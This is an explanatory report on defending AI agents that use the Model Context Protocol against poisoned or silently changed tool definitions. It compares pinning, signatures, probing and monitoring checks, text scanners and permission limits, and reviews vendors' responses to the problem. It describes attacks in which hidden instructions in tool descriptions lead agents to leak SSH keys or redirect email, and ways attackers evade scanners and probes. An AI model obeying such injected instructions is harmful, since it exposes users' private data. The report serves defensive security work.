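| Tasks the benchmark scored as successful | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The last row shows why such an attack could go unnoticed, since the benchmark scored every task as a success even when the agent had worked with false numbers. The number of tainted tasks was the same in all three runs, but 16 tasks is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the reduction is 12.5 to 62.5 percentage points.

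ProbeID raised no false alarms when the servers were genuine, but it used up to 512 probes per check and made 135,111 probe calls, while the agent made 1,417 calls of its own. A simpler version that checked only whether each response was identical did about as well with at most 32 probes per check. It made 8,412 probe calls and left eight tasks tainted. Chen and colleagues chose that setting after seeing earlier results, so it needs testing on new tasks.

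### The seven tools that changed

To measure how stable real tools are, Chen and colleagues probed 59 tools on 16 public servers, recorded the responses, and repeated the probes eleven times over eleven weeks. The servers' version numbers stayed fixed, but the responses of seven tools changed by more than they normally varied at the start.

| Tools | What changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
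| One tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation | The distance from the first responses rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55 | The documentation service it queries, though nobody identified the exact reason |
| Two file tools and one tool on a reference server | The wording of error messages | Reinstallation with a different version of a software library |

The changes in the three weather tools' answers look ordinary, because those answers should change with the weather. The changes in the documentation tool's recommendations may also be ordinary, since pages can be added or revised. But the recommendations drifted steadily, which is less clearly ordinary, especially since two other tools on the same server didn't change at all.

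The other three changes came from a library that checks inputs, not from live data. The servers' packages allowed a range of versions for this library, and reinstalling the same server version brought in a different one, which changed the error messages. These changes were harmless, but a malicious library could be installed the same way, so fixing a server's version number doesn't guarantee that it always runs the same code.

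Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases. Like a check for changed definitions, a behaviour check can show that something is different without showing whether it is hostile. The proportion shouldn't be read as a rate for MCP as a whole, because the researchers chose reputable servers with read-only tools that needed no account.

The simpler version of ProbeID, when applied to the final set of responses, accepted four of the seven changed tools. Three of these had only one recorded probe, too few for the check to refuse anything. The fourth varied so much from the start that no change could have exceeded its threshold.

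### Watching real calls instead

Rostamzadeh and colleagues built a different check, called SHIELD. It sends no probes and learns what is normal from the server's early responses to real calls. It checks later responses for deviations such as missing fields or numbers far outside the earlier range. SHIELD reduced the success rate of their attacks from 69.5% to 42.7%.

SHIELD worked best when an attack left visible traces. When the server returned genuine data about the wrong subject, SHIELD cut the attack's success rate only from 90.6% to 74.0%. It also wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest responses, or about one in 13, though the researchers call this rate low.

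*MCPShield* (2026) tries to judge whether a change is harmful by asking a language model to compare a tool's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and score the drift from 1 to 5. The prompt specifies that changes alone aren't malicious and reserves high scores for behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. This suits a weather service better than a fixed threshold does, but a server may be able to manipulate the model's judgement if the comparison includes text from that server.

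### What behaviour checks cannot see

ProbeID compares responses, so it misses anything a tool does without changing them, such as sending a blind copy of an email. SHIELD has the same weakness, because it also examines only what the server returns.

Probes can also miss the inputs on which a tool misbehaves. All 20 false values that got past ProbeID in the agent experiment came from two tools. One calculated a property of a table of numbers that the agent had created earlier. The probes named tables that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered tools returned the same error. The other tool converted units in batches, and none of its seven possible probes triggered the altered conversions. More probes of the same kind would not have helped in either case.

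Rare misbehaviour is hard to catch even when the probes could trigger it. If a tool gives false answers to 1% of inputs at random, the chance that 48 random probes all miss them is 0.99⁴⁸, or about 62%. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues altered the answers to one input in 20. Even when it used every recorded probe, ProbeID accepted the altered version of 14 of 22 tools.

An operator who learns which inputs are probes could answer those honestly and lie the rest of the time. Secret sampling makes this harder, but in the main agent experiment ProbeID used all of a tool's recorded probes at every check, so an operator could identify them by their repetition.

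*Stateful* tools, whose responses depend on earlier calls, cause a different problem. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that went up by one with each call. By the time of the check, the genuine counter had advanced and no longer matched its recorded responses, so ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. Starting a fresh copy of the server for each check solved this, but a user usually can't restart someone else's remote server. The probes also run the tool, so testing a tool that sends email or deletes files requires a safe copy.

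ProbeID has to record a tool's responses before the tool is compromised. Otherwise, it will accept the compromised behaviour and might reject a repaired version. Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that the timing of an attack therefore matters. If a server behaves well at first to pass a security review, its early responses provide a clean record that can later expose it, but false answers given from the first call can become part of the record.

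## What else protects an agent, and who should enforce it?

A pin shows whether a definition has changed since somebody approved it, but not who wrote it. It also doesn't limit the damage if the model follows a poisoned definition. Signatures, text scanners and restrictions on the agent's access can fill some of these gaps, but somebody has to build them in. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported missing checks to four organisations, all four declined to treat them as flaws in their own software.

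### How ETDI signs a tool definition

A digital signature lets a client check that a text came from whoever holds a particular private key, and that nobody has altered it since. ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface proposed by Bhatt and colleagues, applies this to tool definitions:

1. The provider creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to clients, for example through a trusted registry of keys.
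2. The provider writes a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, then signs all of it with the private key.
3. The client checks the signature with the public key before it shows the tool to the user or the model. It can hide or block a tool with a missing or invalid signature.
4. The client looks up any earlier approval. It asks the user to approve a new tool or a higher version. If the version is the same, it compares a hash of the contents with the stored hash and asks again if they differ.
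5. After approval, the client stores the version, the hash and the permissions.

The last two steps amount to pinning, so ETDI's main addition is the signature. If a server presents an older version than the approved one, the simplified code that Bhatt and colleagues published logs a warning and leaves the response to local policy. As written, however, the code then stores the old version as approved without asking the user. An attacker could use this gap to bring back a definition with a known fault.

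ETDI requires a new signed version whenever a tool's functionality changes. To help enforce this, the definition can include a hash of the formal description of the tool's API. But the provider supplies that hash, and new code can do harm without changing the API. The wallpaper tool in Bhatt and colleagues' own example could therefore start uploading financial documents, keep its definition, and pass every check.

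They also claim that ETDI counters tool poisoning, but they use the term for a malicious tool that impersonates a trusted one. A signature helps against impersonation. Most other researchers use the term for hostile instructions in a tool's description, and a signature doesn't stop a provider from signing a description that contains them.

A variant of ETDI uses OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. A central identity provider issues each tool a token tied to its version and permissions, and can revoke the token after a compromise. Pinning has no equivalent to revocation, so a poisoned definition keeps matching its pin even after it is known to be dangerous. But the OAuth variant requires clients to trust the identity provider, and both publishers and clients have to adopt the system. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that ETDI is feasible, but they argued for its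 security without testing it against attacks.

### An internet draft that combines signatures and pins

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing tool definitions and every message between client and server. Sharif submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, as an individual draft with no formal standing in the standards process. That version was due to expire on 14 September 2026.

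Under the proposal, a client checks the signature on each definition and pins its digest, so the scheme still relies on trust on first use. If the digest changes, the client can alert the user, reject the tool or accept the new text. Accepting the new text would defeat the purpose of the pin, but Sharif advises against doing so only at the two highest of his five trust levels.

The signature can also cover the publisher's web address. If somebody copies a signed definition and serves it from another address, the client can detect the mismatch, which comparing the text alone would miss. However, including the address is optional, and the signature doesn't cover annotations, display titles or output schemas, so a server could relabel a destructive tool as read-only without invalidating the signature or changing the digest.

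Kanellopoulos, in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, describes a scheme that signs seven fields, including those three. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as GitHub or Google, and the Sigstore service issues a short-lived certificate for the signature. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log that allows additions but no edits. If clients accept only signed definitions, an operator who poisons the description for a few selected users has to leave a public trace. Pinning doesn't provide this, because a pin on one user's machine can't show what other users receive. However, someone who takes over the publisher's account can also sign definitions.

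### What a valid signature proves

| What happened | Pin | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| An honest publisher released an update | Mismatch | Valid |
| An intruder rewrote the description on the server but doesn't have the signing key | Mismatch | Invalid |
| A thief signed a new description with the publisher's key or account | Mismatch | Valid |
| The publisher turned hostile and changed the description | Mismatch | Valid |
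| The publisher signed a poisoned description from the start | Match | Valid |
| The publisher changed the code but not the definition | Match | Valid |

A signature proves who published a text, not that the text is safe. Both Sharif and Kanellopoulos make this point about their own schemes. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the attacker ran the server and could have signed both the harmless description and the poisoned one.

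Signing has the clearest benefit when an intruder controls the server but not the signing key. A mismatched pin on its own usually results from ordinary maintenance, but a changed definition with an invalid signature is much stronger evidence of an attack. A client can reasonably block that change without asking the user. If the signature is valid, a reviewer still needs to check the changed definition.

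### Versions and digests in the protocol

In the official MCP registry, each published version must have a unique number, and nobody can change its entry afterwards (Vaughan, 2026, *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility*). But registry entries don't contain tool definitions, so the text that reaches the model can still change. Version numbers can also disagree, as with a reference server Vaughan cites that reported version 1.0.0 while its package listed 0.6.25.

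Proposed guidance on tool versions would require a new major version for any schema change that breaks existing uses. Adding a sentence to a tool's description would not count as such a change, so a poisoned sentence could arrive in a minor update.

Docker, whose software packages programs to run in isolated containers, goes further by tying each MCP server in its own catalogue to one exact revision of the server's source code. This could hold back a malicious code update like the one in `postmark-mcp` until the catalogue moved to the new revision. It wouldn't stop a server like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, whose code contained both descriptions from the start.

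Two formal proposals would bring more of this work into MCP itself. SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool. It had not entered the specification by 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design decision by the developers of a program that manages MCP servers. SEP-1766 does not appear beside the proposals with neighbouring numbers in Model Context Protocol's official index, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, which suggests that nobody has accepted it. Its absence doesn't mean it was rejected, because a proposal needs a sponsor before formal review begins.

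A published digest would add less security than it seems to, because a hostile server could supply a correct digest along with its new description, and clients can already compute the digest themselves. The main gain would be a shared format, which would let a company approve a definition once for every client. MCP Hangar has built its own version and rejected automatic pinning on first use as a security risk. It requires an administrator to approve each digest, so protection at first contact depends on how carefully the administrator reads the definition.

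SEP-1763 is a proposal to standardise *interceptors*, programs that examine or change messages between an agent and its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter*, dated 21 April 2026, divides them into validators, which pass or fail a message, and mutators, which alter it. The charter lists the proposal as a draft, but MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026) reports that the original closed on 22 April and that a revised text, still open on 1 May, replaced it.

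A validator could compare each tool list with the user's pins, so developers would no longer have to build a separate proxy for every product. In the sequence MCP Hangar describes, validators check incoming messages before mutators change them, so the pin would apply to the text as the server sent it. Interceptors can also have a "fail open" setting, which lets messages through when the check breaks. This setting suits logging, but a pin that used it would give no protection during an outage.

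Shaikh and Montaruli suggest another change to the protocol, a field that labels a description as prose or instructions. The server would presumably fill in this label, as it does with annotations, so an attacker could label a command as prose.

### What simple text checks catch

A scanner can examine a definition before anyone approves it, when a pin has no earlier version to compare it with. Shaikh and Montaruli built one with three simple checks. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

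| Check | Attack scenarios rejected, of 45 | Harmless descriptions flagged, of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| A command followed by a tool name or web address | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

The other checks caught nothing that the check for commands missed. The length check rejected two scenarios, and the check for commands also caught both. The check for encoded text looked for two common encodings, but the attacks used ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet.

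Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that had good reason to mention another tool, such as advice to use a newer file reader instead. The weather tool's instruction to call `get_location` first would probably cause a false alarm for the same reason. Nine flags across ten servers is manageable for a person installing one server, but a program that rejected every flagged tool would block some legitimate ones.

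The 25 missed scenarios included attacks in tool results, which a description scanner does not check. Others presented the instruction as a policy, wrote it in another language or hid it in invisible characters. The count also gives every scenario equal weight, regardless of how dangerous it is, even though the scanner missed the attack on how models fill in parameters, which had the highest success rate of any class at 51.9%.

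An attacker can also run a public scanner before publishing and reword the description until it passes. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a success rate of 84.2% for the automatically optimised descriptions in *MCP-ITP*, which also evaded detection. They conclude that scanning is a partial control and should be used alongside checks for changed definitions and checks on tool results.

### Looking inside the model

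MindGuard, which shares several authors with the MCPTox benchmark, examines the model instead of the text. It uses *attention*, the internal values that determine how strongly each part of the context affects what the model writes next. In principle, this could reveal that a tool description from one server influenced a call to another server's tool. A confirmation prompt usually doesn't show that influence.

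Shaikh and Montaruli report that MindGuard has a precision of 94–99%, so nearly all of its alarms were correct. Precision doesn't measure missed attacks, and it falls when attacks are rare, as it does for a text filter. A detector that catches 95% of attacks with 99% precision when half of all cases are attacks would have a precision of only about 9% if 1 case in 1,000 were an attack.

The larger obstacle is that companies that offer models over the internet don't usually expose their attention values, so developers who use these services can't run MindGuard. It could suit organisations that run open models on their own machines, and a model provider could build a similar check into its service.

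### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Limits on permissions and data flow are meant to work even if the other defences fail and the model follows the attacker's instructions. They remove something the attack needs, such as access to a file or a way to send data out.

The developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can reach private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations describes how a client could treat a session as tainted once untrusted content enters it, then block or question any action that could send data out.

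An untrusted server brings untrusted content into a session through its tool descriptions and provides an outgoing channel through its tools' arguments. Both are present before the user types anything, so adding private data is enough to make a leak possible. The safest rule is to keep private data out of any session that includes such a server, but this prevents many of the combinations people want agents for.

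Narrower limits help against some attacks and not others, as Invariant Labs' two original experiments illustrate.

| Limit | Addition tool that collected private files | Addition tool that redirected email |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read files only in the current project | Keeps the SSH key out of reach | No effect |
| The agent can email only approved recipients | No effect | Stops the redirected message |
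| The agent can't contact unknown web addresses | No effect if it can still call the malicious server | No effect, because the trusted server sends the email |
| The agent can't call untrusted servers after reading private files | Stops the files from leaving | No effect, because the email server is trusted |

Network restrictions can miss tool poisoning attacks. In about half of Shaikh and Montaruli's successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server. The agent had permission to use that connection, so a firewall that blocked every unfamiliar address would have let the call through.

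The same tests accidentally provide evidence that limiting execution works. The AG2 framework rarely completed outgoing requests, and none reached the attacker's web server. In 24 of the 37 successful attacks on AG2, the agent only read the planted file. The same limitation may also have blocked legitimate requests, but the tests didn't measure that.

Bhatt and colleagues propose a deliberate version, in which a separate policy program approves or refuses each call. It checks which tool is making the call, the action requested, the file or account involved, and circumstances such as the user's department and stated purpose. The policy could then stop a weather tool from opening a financial report, whatever the tool's description contained.

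Shadowing is harder for such a program to stop, because the harmful call goes to a trusted tool. The policy would have to restrict the action itself, for example by checking the recipient of each email. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that every check adds delay and that detailed policies take expertise to write.

Annotations can inform these policies, but they don't enforce anything, according to the Model Context Protocol post. A guarantee that a tool can't leak data has to come from a sandbox or network controls. Optional limits protect only the people who turn them on, and the post reports that about 17% of users enable the read-only mode of GitHub's server.

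### Twelve configurations without a deliberate check

Shaikh and Montaruli audited the code of the eleven frameworks and the OpenAI baseline to find where each framework passes a server's description to the model. None of them checked the description for commands, encoded text, web addresses or unusual length, and none compared one tool list with the next.

Some frameworks have features that could be mistaken for protection against tool poisoning. Agno can ask the user to confirm a tool call, but it doesn't examine the tool description that led to the call. The smolagents sandbox limits what harmful code can do after the model has followed the poisoned text. Pydantic AI checks that an input schema has the right structure, but it treats the description as ordinary text.

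Pinning tool definitions and scanning their text would add negligible delay, since neither requires running another model. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that the obstacle is deciding who is responsible, not technical difficulty.

None of the eleven libraries in the audit examines tool descriptions, so developers can't rely on them for this. The audit didn't cover applications built with these libraries, which may have their own checks.

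### Five reports and five rejections

Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations before publishing their results.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP SDK | Rug pulls | The host should review tool calls |
| LangChain | Authenticity of tool data | The library should pass on what the server sends |
| LangChain | Arguments that bypass schema validation | The software works as intended |
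| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changed schemas | The attacker must already control a server that the documentation treats as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet the servers they configure |

Shaikh and Montaruli quote only a sentence or two from each reply, so the vendors may have had other reasons. Microsoft's reply is also about its own AutoGen, not the community-run AG2 that the researchers tested.

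The SDK maintainers argued that protection must come from the host, not from "a notification the attacker controls". A hostile server can indeed change a tool without sending a notification, and the host has information that the SDK lacks, including what the user approved and which other tools are available. But a pin doesn't depend on that notification. Reviewing calls is also a poor substitute for reviewing definitions, because a call that redirects an email looks like an ordinary request to a trusted server.

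LangChain argues that developers need to know that a library delivers exactly what a server sent, and that a hidden filter could break legitimate tools in thousands of applications. Shaikh and Montaruli's own scanner raised nine false alarms, which shows how easily this could happen. A filter that rewrote descriptions would also interfere with signature checks. But a library can compare two definitions and report a difference without altering either, so LangChain's argument is much stronger against filtering than against pinning.

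Microsoft's argument works best for servers that run on the user's own machine. A malicious program there can often read the user's files directly, even if its tool description is clean. Every security design depends on trusting something, and developers already trust the other software packages they install. The argument is weaker for remote servers. A user may trust a remote weather service to report the weather without trusting it to direct their email. The service's operator can't open the user's files, but a poisoned description can give the operator that access through the agent.

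deepset compared an MCP server to any other outside service that a company connects to its software. The company knows what data it holds and what the agent can do, so it is better placed than a framework developer to decide which servers are acceptable. deepset also promised to make the implications clearer in its documentation. The comparison breaks down in one respect, because an ordinary program handles a weather service's reply as data, while a model may follow the text as an instruction.

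### Can users vet the servers they install?

Shaikh and Montaruli reply that Microsoft and deepset assume a boundary that doesn't exist when servers arrive through a supply chain. For example, someone who uses a server from a shared configuration file may not have chosen that server.

They support this with a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers, 40.55% of which had no authentication. That is weak support, since a server that lets anyone connect isn't necessarily malicious and doesn't necessarily let strangers edit its tools. The `postmark-mcp` and fake Oura server incidents are stronger evidence, since both servers could look legitimate to somebody deciding whether to install them.

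Users can still read a definition before approving it, and a company can restrict its staff to servers that it has reviewed. But neither can realistically reread every definition each time an agent connects, or inspect the code on somebody else's machine. Software can easily do the rereading. Vetting a server means little if the text can change afterwards without anyone noticing, so deepset's advice to vet servers is as much an argument for pinning as against it.

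Government advice on MCP also addresses the organisations that deploy it. Shaikh and Montaruli cite one such warning, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation* (2026). Deployers control some of the most important decisions, such as which files an agent can open and which model it runs on. Since models differ so widely in their resistance to poisoned descriptions, Shaikh and Montaruli argue that the choice of model is itself a security decision. But no model provider guarantees a level of resistance by contract, and an update could change a model's resistance.

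The host is the best place to enforce a pin because it receives each definition before the model does and can ask the user about a change. But many hosts are small applications whose developers rely on a framework for nearly all their MCP handling. If the framework compared definitions by default and let the application decide how to respond, those developers would be protected without needing to know about the attack. This would also address LangChain's objection, because the library would still deliver the server's text unchanged.
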